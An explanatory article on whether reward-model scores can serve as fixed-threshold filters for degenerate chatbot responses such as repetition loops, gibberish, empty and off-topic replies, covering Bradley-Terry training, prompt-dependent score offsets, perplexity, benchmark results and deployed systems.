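# Using reward-model scores to filter out degenerate chatbot responses

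## What a reward-model score is and what counts as a degenerate response

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on human preferences, so a higher score means people are more likely to prefer the response. Developers build reward models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which an optimiser adjusts the chatbot so that its responses get higher scores. Since a reward model returns a number for any text, engineers can also use it as a filter by discarding every response that scores below a chosen cut-off.

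The filter is meant to remove degenerate responses, which fail as replies, such as a sentence repeated until the response hits the length limit, gibberish, an empty message, or an answer to a different question. An acceptable response works as a reply, even if a better one is possible. Whether a score cut-off can separate the two groups depends on what the score measures, which in turn depends on how the reward model produces it.

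### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model begins as a copy of a language model, whose last layer gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually convert the copy into a reward model. They either add a linear layer with one output or replace the final layers with such a layer. The network then reads the prompt and the response together, and its one output is the score.

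Each training example consists of a prompt, the response a person chose as better, and the response they rejected. Some projects also record how strong the preference was, but the standard training objective uses only which response was chosen. The people choosing don't judge whether either response is good or bad in itself.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 whose original use, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recount, was to rank competitors such as sports teams from the results of their matches. It makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

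P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)

Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives times for soft and hard eggs, response B repeats "boil the egg" forty times, and the annotator picks A. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69.

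The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals one minus the predicted probability that the preferred response, A, beats B. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, it is 0.18 if A has the higher score and 0.82 if B does. Once B scores five points below A, it falls to 0.007. Training therefore pushes a looping response's score below that of the good answer it lost to, but barely lowers it further once the gap is large. The loss also doesn't fix a zero point. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't affect training.

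According to Sun and colleagues, the formula assumes that each response has a fixed true value for its prompt, that each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than sport does. A given response typically appears in one comparison, whereas in Chatbot Arena, a public contest between chatbots, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model must therefore predict the score of a new response from features of its text. The training responses usually come from a working chatbot, so outright gibberish is probably rare among them, and the reward model then has to extrapolate to score it.

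Researchers usually test a reward model by its within-prompt accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the preferred of two responses to the same prompt. Guessing gives 50%. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older preference collections has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because the annotators disagree. Most of those pairs compare two usable replies, and telling them apart takes a finer distinction than a filter needs to make.

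### Kinds of degenerate response

Research papers often use "degeneration" to mean repetition alone. Here it covers four kinds of failure, of which the repetition loop is the best studied. Researchers detect loops with simple counting rules. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) defines a loop as a phrase of at least 10 characters that repeats at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any run of 30 tokens that appears at least 20 times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead scores repetition on a continuous scale. It calculates the share of two-token sequences in the response that are distinct, does the same for three- and four-token sequences, and subtracts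 the product of the three shares from one. If half the sequences of each length are distinct, the response scores 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875.

A response can repeat itself without being degenerate. A user may ask for the same line ten times, and a brute-force search through candidate numbers repeats one template with a new value each time. To identify such cases, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, told their automatic judge to check whether deleting every occurrence but the first would remove information that the task needs. Human reviewers confirmed 97 to 99% of the judge's loop verdicts. Most of the verdicts they overturned concerned enumerations and searches that were still contributing to the task.

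Gibberish is text that means nothing to a reader. A badly chosen remedy for loops can produce it. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, examined the frequency penalty, which makes each token less likely the more often it has already appeared. In long outputs, the penalty eventually suppresses common tokens that any sentence needs, and the text collapses into runs of one token after another.

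Empty and truncated replies fail because they leave out all or part of the answer. Truncation overlaps with looping because loops seldom end by themselves. In Kwon and Zou's data, more than 96% of loops ran to the maximum length. But a sound answer can also hit the limit and stop mid-sentence. That answer should pass a check for loops but fail a check for completeness.

The remaining kind of degenerate response is a fluent reply that has nothing to do with the prompt. Every sentence may be correct and well written, so a reader can detect the failure only by comparing the reply with the prompt. Lambert and colleagues included a milder version in RewardBench, their test set for reward models, where some of the rejected responses look polished but answer a different, similar prompt.

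Wrong answers and unsafe answers are separate categories from degenerate responses. A wrong answer addresses the prompt but contains errors, like the buggy programs that RewardBench pairs with correct ones. An unsafe answer may be harmful because it is accurate, relevant and well written. RewardBench tests safety with pairs in which the better response is a refusal and the worse one is dangerous or offensive text. It also includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, for which a refusal is the worse response. Wrong and unsafe answers can be as fluent as acceptable ones, so evidence that a filter catches loops is not evidence that it catches wrong or unsafe answers.

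### How common degeneration is

Kwon and Zou found loops in 6.8% of generations from sixteen models with openly available weights. The rate was 1.9% for the DeepSeek family and 10.3% for Qwen. Each prompt was just a fragment such as "Actually,", a vague announcement, or bare punctuation. They also left out the chat template, the wrapper of role markers and standing instructions that a chat product puts around a user's message. When they restored it, the models often briefly asked what the user wanted.

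Ordinary chat replies also tend to be shorter. The loops began on average about 3,000 characters into DeepSeek outputs and about 6,900 characters into outputs from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. A two-paragraph chat reply ends well before either point. The 6.8% is best read as a rate for long, undirected text.

The rate of looping on real prompts varies with the task. De Negri and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three instruction-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters. People checked every response in the test sets that reached the length limit and that the automatic judge could rule on. On mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following prompts, 3.2% of responses from Apertus looped, compared with 7.8% from Llama and 8.6% from Mistral. On competitive programming and medical questions, the rates were 0.2% for Apertus and 1.1% for both Llama and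 Mistral. Looping also varies with the form of the output. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran two small models at their developers' recommended settings. Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of generations on prompts for prose and 21% on prompts for structured output such as tables, lists and data records. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning are more prone to loops, especially at low temperature, which makes the choice of each token less random. Pipis and colleagues found that on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, the small OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses at its least random setting, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely looped. Ginart and colleagues judge that the leading chat models have largely overcome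 the problem, but report that these models still loop in real products, citing the code editor Cursor as an example.

A reasonable guess is that fewer than 1% of responses loop in everyday chat with a strong current model, and several percent do with small open models on long or structured tasks. Eshra and colleagues point out, however, that loops are rare enough under ordinary prompts for average-case tests to miss them. If one response in 10,000 loops, a test of 1,000 responses will most likely contain none. All of these figures count only loops, not gibberish, empty replies or fluent but irrelevant ones.

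### Why perplexity alone misses loops

A filter based on perplexity, which measures how predictable a response is, would take less compute. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model assigns to each token. Text to which the model assigns low probability has high perplexity, so rejecting high-perplexity responses should catch much gibberish.

In a loop, by contrast, the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens rise. Pipis and colleagues observed that they look fairly normal when the loop begins and increase with every repetition. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) shows the same pattern when one sentence about a cemetery is pasted repeatedly, with the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly approaching their maximum. Chen and Wang tested eleven models and found that the probabilities climbed steeply within the first few repetitions. After 200 repetitions,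 even the model with the lowest probabilities gave the loop's typical next token a probability of about 0.998.

The effect on the average is large. If a response opens with 100 ordinary tokens at a probability of 0.3 each and then loops for 900 tokens at 0.99 each, its perplexity is 1.14, compared with 3.3 for the opening alone. The response therefore scores better on this measure with the loop than without it.

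Reversing the rule, so that it flags unusually high confidence, helps with loops. De Negri and colleagues flagged stretches of such text, using a threshold meant to affect no more than 5% of healthy responses, and caught between 84% and 100% of the loops, depending on the model and the exact measure. But predictable text is often good. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) traced highly predictable passages back to training data and found standard legal disclaimers and licence terms among them. They also found coherent passages that had high perplexity when scored without their context, and concluded that the measure is doubtful as a detector of degeneration. A fluent but irrelevant response can pass both an upper and a lower limit on perplexity, because its sentences are ordinary. The main reason to consider a reward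 model instead is that it scores the response together with the prompt and has been trained on human judgements of whole replies.

### Threshold filters and their measures

A threshold filter computes the score of each response and rejects those below a fixed number, the threshold. What happens to a rejected response is a separate choice: the system might generate another, or drop the example from a training set. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 responses, of which 200 are degenerate, with these results:

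| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all responses that are degenerate before filtering (200 of 10,000, or 2%). The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of degenerate responses that the filter rejects (180 of 200, or 90%). The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly rejects (490 of 9,800, or 5%). Precision is the share of rejected responses that are degenerate (180 of 670, or 27%). Nearly three of every four rejections are therefore mistakes, even though the filter catches most degenerate responses and rejects few acceptable ones. If the base rate were 0.2%, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, precision would drop to 3.5%.

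Accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that rejects nothing would classify 98% of responses correctly, more than the 94.9% achieved by the filter in the table. De Negri and colleagues instead fix a maximum false-alarm rate in advance. They choose a threshold that flags at most 5% of the healthy responses in one set, then measure the catch rate on another set. Their detectors use a model's internal activity, but the procedure works for any score. The same threshold can behave differently on different prompts. In their tests, the false-alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.6% on familiar kinds of prompt but fell below 1% on unfamiliar ones.

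AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn acceptable response outscores a randomly drawn degenerate one. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. If three acceptable responses score 2, 1 and −1 and two degenerate ones score 0 and −3, the acceptable response scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.83. Unlike within-prompt accuracy, AUC compares responses to different prompts, as does a filter that applies one threshold to all prompts.

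In the same experiments, a rule that checked only whether a response had hit the length limit reached an AUC of about 0.999 for loops, because every loop counted there had run to the limit. A reward model that matched this figure on loops alone would have added nothing to a length check.

### Three views of the score as a filter

Some argue that the score works as a filter because broken text scores below working text on almost any prompt, so a low enough threshold removes mostly failures. Sceptics answer that training only compares answers to the same prompt, so the score only ranks those answers and a fixed threshold can mean different things on different prompts. Others accept the aim but prefer either an absolute scale, on which a given number stands for the same quality everywhere, or separate checks such as a repetition counter and a test for empty replies. These disagreements are largely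 testable. The open questions are whether scores for different prompts share a common scale, which kinds of degenerate response score low, which acceptable responses score just as low, and how much the two groups can overlap before false alarms outweigh the failures caught. It is also unclear whether a score built from preferences can screen for safety, and whether any separation lasts when the responses come from a new model or when developers optimise them against the score.

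## The view that scores are good enough to filter with

The case for filtering by score is that rejecting failed responses is much easier than finding the best one. Two careful people may disagree about which of two good answers on boiling an egg is better, but neither would prefer forty repetitions of "boil the egg". If a reward model's errors are roughly the same size on all responses, they will often reverse the order of two responses of similar quality but seldom the order of two that differ greatly in quality.

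Suppose a score equals the response's true quality plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. If two responses to a prompt differ in quality by 0.2 points, the better one gets the higher score 56% of the time. That rises to 94% for a difference of 2.2 points and 99.8% for 4 points. A reward model could therefore rank close pairs little better than chance and still score nearly all broken text below working text.

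### Clear pairs and close pairs

The reward models behind Llama 2, Meta's family of chatbots, follow this pattern. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to write a prompt, choose between two responses from different versions of the chatbot, and say how much better the chosen one was. They trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, then measured within-prompt accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

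| Annotator's verdict on the preferred response | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Close pairs pull the overall accuracy down to 64.5%, which looks too weak for any practical use, but the annotators also agreed less with each other on those pairs. Touvron and colleagues argued that accuracy on the more distinct pairs mattered most for improving the chatbot, and this argument applies even more strongly to a filter.

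They also changed the training loss in a way that should help a filter. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores, and made the margin larger when the annotator's preference was stronger:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response − margin)

In the egg example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 gave a loss of 0.20. With a margin of 1, the same scores give a loss of 0.47, so training pushes them further apart. The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs that were easier to separate.

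However, the 94.3% measures how accurately the model orders pairs of responses, not how many bad responses a filter would catch. Both scores in a correctly ordered pair can fall on the same side of a threshold. In Meta's safety data, only 18% of comparisons had one safe and one unsafe response, while 47% had two safe responses and 35% had two unsafe ones. A safety filter should pass both responses in a safe pair and reject both in an unsafe pair, whichever scores higher.

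Pair accuracy also overstates how well a threshold would work when every pair does contain one good and one bad response. In the simple model above, an accuracy of 94.3% corresponds to a quality gap of about 2.2 points. A threshold halfway between the two groups would then misjudge 13% of the good responses and 13% of the bad ones. A good response with an unluckily low score still wins its pair if the bad one scores even lower, but a threshold rejects it regardless. Even at a pair accuracy of 99.8%, the halfway threshold misjudges 2.3% of each group. This calculation also assumes that all prompts share one scale, which favors the threshold.

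The helpfulness column is probably more relevant to degenerate responses, and it shows an accuracy of only 80.7% on the clearest pairs. But loops and gibberish were probably rare even among the "significantly" worse responses, as they are in most preference data. The optimistic view therefore relies on extrapolating the table's trend to failures more blatant than any it was measured on. This is reasonable, but the table can't confirm it.

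### Agreement with ratings of single responses

A threshold judges one response at a time, so the score must be meaningful without a second response for comparison. To test this, Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate the quality of answers to helpfulness and safety prompts on a 7-point scale, then compared the ratings with the reward models' scores. They judged the scores well calibrated overall and concluded that developers can use them as a point-wise metric, which measures a single response, even though the reward models were trained on pairs. They also applied a fixed cut-off of 0.15 to the safety score when training the chatbot.

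Training on pairs could plausibly produce such a measure because a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. If incoherent text loses its comparison on prompts about cooking, tax and poetry alike, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to lower the score for incoherence in general. The loss doesn't require this, but a network trained to predict millions of comparisons from features of the text would probably reuse what it learns. The features of degenerate text, such as repetition or a missing answer, should be among the easiest to reuse.

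The calibration result is the most direct support for the view, but that support is limited. It shows that scores agree with ratings, which is different from knowing the probability that a response is acceptable. Scores can also rise with ratings on average while many responses are far from the trend, and this matters because a threshold is applied to each response individually. The ratings are also noisy. When Meta's annotators compared the helpfulness of chatbots on a 7-point scale, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic for which 1 is perfect. Touvron and colleagues also warned that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). As a safeguard, they tracked a second, more general reward model, and they had not yet seen the scores diverge from human preferences.

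### Benchmark results on easy and off-topic responses

Public benchmarks offer a wider check because they test many reward models on the same pairs of answers. The chat section of RewardBench has 358 pairs, which test the basic ability to recognise a thorough and correct answer. In 100 of them, one answer is from GPT-4 Turbo and the other is from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker early chatbot. In another 28, one answer was rated 10 and the other 1. The seven highest-ranked open models in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results scored between 96.9% and 99.4% on this section, with an average of about 98%.

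The same seven models scored between 57% and 77% on the 456 pairs of the harder chat section. Some of those pairs compare two answers with similar ratings, and struggling to rank them isn't a reason against using the scores as a filter. But most of the pairs are adversarial, and many of these include a polished but off-target answer that a filter should reject. So in 2024, the 98% score on easy pairs didn't extend to every kind of failure.

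Reward models have since improved on this point. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three others, so guessing gives 25%. The Focus domain tests for off-topic and unresponsive answers. Each of its 495 prompts comes with one proper answer and three that don't fit the prompt. To create those three, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter the prompt slightly and used responses to the altered version.

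The highest-scoring model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the correct answer for 98.4% of the Focus prompts and failed on about eight. Its accuracy was 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". This is the same pattern as in Llama 2, but the reward model is much better and the easy category now contains one of the failures that a filter is meant to catch. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the model using only the Bradley-Terry loss (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). They also trained an experimental version with added pairs whose preference labels they had reversed, and it reached 99.2% on Focus.

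Larger reward models do better on Focus, up to a point. Liu and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 79.4%, while one with 4 billion scored 96.6%. General-purpose chatbots did worse than the good reward models when Malik and colleagues used them as judges, with Claude Opus 4 scoring 86.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.5%. On the 2025 evidence, a fairly small specialised model detects off-topic replies better than a frontier chatbot and costs much less to run on every response.

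The overall benchmark averages are less informative about filtering. On the original RewardBench, the best Skywork model averages 97.8%, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance there as close to saturation. Liu and colleagues caution that gains from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench don't consistently carry over to other tests. On RewardBench 2, the highest average that *Skill-RM* (2026) reports for a reward model that outputs a plain score is 84.1%, for the same Skywork model that led in 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *RewardBench 2*, which covers 188 models, marks the benchmark as not saturated. But most of the points that models lose there are for mathematics, facts and exact instructions, where the worse response may still be a serviceable reply.

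The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 comes closer to testing what a threshold filter needs. Its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have several correct answers. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A filter likewise needs acceptable responses to score close together, with a clear drop below them. The Skywork model with 98.4% on Focus scored 81.2% on Ties, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.3%. The incorrect answers in Ties are wrong rather than broken, so degenerate ones might well score even lower. But Ties, like every other test in the benchmark, only compares responses to the same prompt.

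Benchmark scores predict how well reward models select the best response from a set. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 candidate responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The correlation was lower for the benchmark's Focus domain, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the tasks not testing that skill. None of the benchmark's six domains targets loops, gibberish or empty replies, so the argument that reward models catch these failures assumes that such failures are easier to recognise than a fluent answer to the wrong question.

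### Scores in deployed and experimental systems

Engineers were scoring chatbot replies before the current kind of reward model existed. MILABOT, an entry in Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize competition, generated many candidate replies and used a neural network to score them. The network learned from almost 200,000 crowdworker labels, ranging from 1 (makes no sense) to 5 (excellent). Choosing by score lowered the share of "very poor" replies by about 30 percentage points compared with choosing randomly among the candidates, but about 46% of the replies selected by score were still poor or very poor.

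Part of the problem was that a system that picks the highest-scoring reply has to send one even when every candidate is bad, whereas a threshold could have rejected them all. But the scorer was also weak. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with the crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers also tended to overrate bland replies that would fit any conversation, so the developers lowered some of those labels. MILABOT's scorer used hand-designed features of the text, so its error rate is a poor guide to the error rates of models like Skywork's.

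A larger trial tested whether most of the benefit comes from removing bad replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, a reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. Other users, chosen at random, talked to the same chatbot without the reward model.

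Chai sometimes asked users to rate a reply from one to four stars. Only 1.6% of the rated replies got one star and 3.1% got two, while 84.3% got four. Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models on these ratings and measured how much each lengthened the average conversation:

| What the reward model learned to predict | Change in conversation length |
|---|---|
| Two or more stars | +8.70% ± 2.54 |
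| Three or more stars | +9.81% ± 2.57 |
| Four stars | +1.24% ± 2.47 |

They took this to suggest that avoiding one- and two-star replies matters more than favouring four-star ones. If so, a system that only screens out the worst replies could provide much of the benefit of one that tries to find the best. The two-star and four-star results differ by about 7.5 points, with a combined uncertainty of about 3.5, so the direction of the difference is fairly credible but its size is not. Another explanation is that the line between three and four stars depends more on each user's habits, which would make four-star ratings harder to predict.

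Conversation length measures engagement rather than quality. A user may stay for a reply that flatters or provokes, and may give one star to a coherent but dull reply. The training target also matters a great deal. A reward model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation lengthened conversations by about 51%. Chai's system also selected the best of four replies, with no cut-off score below which replies were rejected. Its reward models were trained on labels for single replies rather than on comparisons between replies, so their success doesn't show that scores from pairwise training would work the same way.

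The trial also measured the effect of delay, which matters for any filter that generates a new reply after a rejection. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A filter that wrongly rejects many good replies could lose more engagement through waiting than it gains by removing bad ones.

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, applied fixed thresholds to individual responses to compare four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the original, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses, one after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one after both. DPO trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave the responses scores mostly between −10 and +3. On 50 prompts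 that contained the words "kill", "murder" or "rape", a response counted as harmless if it scored at least −3. On 50 ordinary prompts, a response counted as helpful if it scored above −2.

| Version of OPT-350M | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

The original model's helpfulness rate is far below those of the trained models, as the optimistic view predicts. Pant also observed that several of the original model's replies were empty, incomplete or irrelevant, and that such replies tended to score very low. This is encouraging for a filter against degenerate responses, though Pant doesn't count the cases. It is a defect in the harmlessness rate, however, because an empty reply to a request for help with a murder harms nobody but counts as harmful if it scores below −3.

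Pant chose the cut-offs after inspecting a range of scored samples, in which harmful responses consistently scored below −4 and neutral ones between about −2 and +1. The test responses had no separate human verdicts, so the results can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. The harmlessness figures look especially fragile. Average scores on the violent prompts ranged only from −3.52 to −3.68 across the four versions, close to the cut-off, so a small shift in the cut-off could change the rates considerably. The difference between 36% and 48% is only six responses. Pant also limited every response to 50 tokens, which probably left many of them unfinished. The reward model was trained partly on the collection of conversations that supplied the test prompts.

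Errors in a score threshold matter less when developers are cleaning training data, because throwing away a good example does little harm if plenty remain. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) examines scores for Tulu, a public collection of prompts and responses for training chatbots. The scores come from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which had the highest accuracy on easy chat pairs (99.4%) among the leading models in Lambert and colleagues' results. *Fixing It in Post* suggests keeping examples that score at least 0 or 1 to get a cleaner set, and using scores of −3 or lower to find problem cases for further work.

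These cut-offs, too, were chosen by looking at the distribution of scores, which differs by task. Scores for information seeking, reasoning and data analysis are fairly close to zero, while those for advice, brainstorming and creative writing extend down to −12. A cut-off at 0 or 1 would therefore leave mostly mathematics and coding. *Fixing It in Post* interprets the long tails as a sign of many poor answers to open-ended prompts, but a reward model that scores all answers to such prompts lower would produce the same pattern.

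## The view that scores only rank answers to the same prompt

Sceptics of threshold filtering argue that the usual training does not prevent a reward model from giving lower scores to all answers to some prompts. Such a shift could explain the Tulu scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) state this view most clearly in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They hold that a score from a Bradley-Terry reward model is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. On this view, a developer can use the scores to keep the best of ten responses to a prompt, but not to reject every response below a fixed score.

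### Why training leaves the offsets free

Take a trained reward model and add an amount c(prompt) to each of its scores. This prompt offset can differ from prompt to prompt, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the gap becomes:

[score of A + c(prompt)] − [score of B + c(prompt)] = score of A − score of B

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding an offset c that depends only on the prompt leaves the total loss over the training set unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives this proof, which holds for any function c. Training therefore never fixes where zero lies for a given prompt.

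Suppose two reward models score a good answer and a loop for the egg prompt and for a prompt that asks for a poem:

| Response | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Egg prompt, good answer | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Egg prompt, loop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poem prompt, good answer | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Poem prompt, loop | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The two models have the same loss. A threshold of 1 separates the good responses from the degenerate ones under the first model, but no threshold does so under the second, because the second model scores the good poem below the looping response about eggs.

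The margin that Touvron and colleagues added for Llama 2 doesn't change this, because the loss still depends only on the gap between the two scores. The same is true of a variant by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, which multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference.

Preference labels lack information about absolute quality. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and also compared it with another response. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two ratings, so a pair rated 4 and 3 can produce the same "slightly better" verdict as a pair rated 1 and 0. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid when the responses were too bad for a choice to make sense. The developers left those verdicts out of the training data, although a filter most needs low scores in these cases.

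Developers could tolerate free offsets because training a chatbot doesn't depend on them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, proves that reward models differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal chatbot. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting chatbot. With that penalty, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to:

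starting probability × exp(score / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty

An offset multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to one. A threshold filter compares each score with a fixed number, so the offset does not cancel.

### How offsets weaken a threshold

The damage depends on how large the offsets are compared with the gap between acceptable and degenerate responses. Suppose that, for any one prompt, acceptable responses score 3 points higher on average than degenerate ones, and that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between an acceptable and a degenerate score then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = √2. Within-prompt accuracy is the chance that this difference is positive:

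Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 98%

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z.

Now let the prompts have normally distributed offsets with a standard deviation of 3, and pool the responses to many prompts. The variance of the scores in each group rises from 1 to 1 + 9 = 10. An acceptable and a degenerate response drawn from the pool almost always answer different prompts, so their offsets don't cancel, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(10 + 10) = √20. The AUC is therefore:

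Φ(3/√20) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 75%

The reward model ranks responses to the same prompt as well as it did before. But if the threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 5%, the catch rate falls from 91% to 24%:

| Standard deviation of offsets | Within-prompt accuracy | AUC | Catch rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.98 | 91% |
| 1 | 98% | 0.93 | 68% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.83 | 38% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.75 | 24% |

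Offsets a third as large as the gap already reduce the catch rate by a quarter. Besides normality, the calculation assumes that a prompt's offset is independent of other prompts' offsets, of the random variation in each score, and of how often the prompt produces degenerate responses. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Chen and Wang's small models, for example, looped more on prompts for tables and lists than on prompts for prose. A threshold will catch more loops than the table suggests if the reward model gives loop-prone prompts low offsets, and fewer if it gives them high offsets.

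### Why same-prompt benchmarks miss the problem

Adding 100 points to every score on half of RewardBench's prompts would not change the reward model's accuracy. Such offsets would also not affect the results on off-topic answers, the results in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, or the choice of the best of several replies, as in Chai's system. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that offsets matter only when a decision pools responses to different prompts.

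Most of the evidence for filtering by score therefore has no bearing on offsets. The main exception is the Llama 2 check, which compared scores with ratings of single responses across many prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. It recommends judging a reward model by its calibration, its effects in use and its accuracy on held-out pairs, although accuracy on same-prompt pairs cannot reveal an offset.

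Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best reward model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in its pair. They conclude from this that a score alone isn't enough to tell whether a response is good.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. When the scores of two equally large groups of responses overlap, there is normally some score at which a response is equally likely to belong to either group. That would be true even if the reward model scored every prompt on exactly the same scale. Many rejected responses in RewardBench are also usable replies. The range does show that zero isn't a natural cut-off. A threshold of 0 or 1, like those suggested for Tulu, would be near the top of this model's scale.

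### Scoring against a reference

On this view, the remedy is to compare a response only with others to the same prompt. A system can generate several responses and keep the best, although, like MILABOT, it then can't reject them all. Alternatively, it can take a response's score and subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, developed this idea for training chatbots. They define a response as good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives:

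P(good) = σ(score of response − score of reference)

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt cancels the offset, which is in both scores, and lets the threshold be set as a probability. A filter that rejects responses with less than a 5% chance of beating the reference would reject those scoring more than 2.9 points below it. In the example with an AUC of 0.75, subtracting the score of one acceptable reference per prompt would raise the AUC to 0.93. The AUC would stay below the original 0.98 because the reference score also varies randomly, but averaging the scores of twelve references would nearly close the gap.

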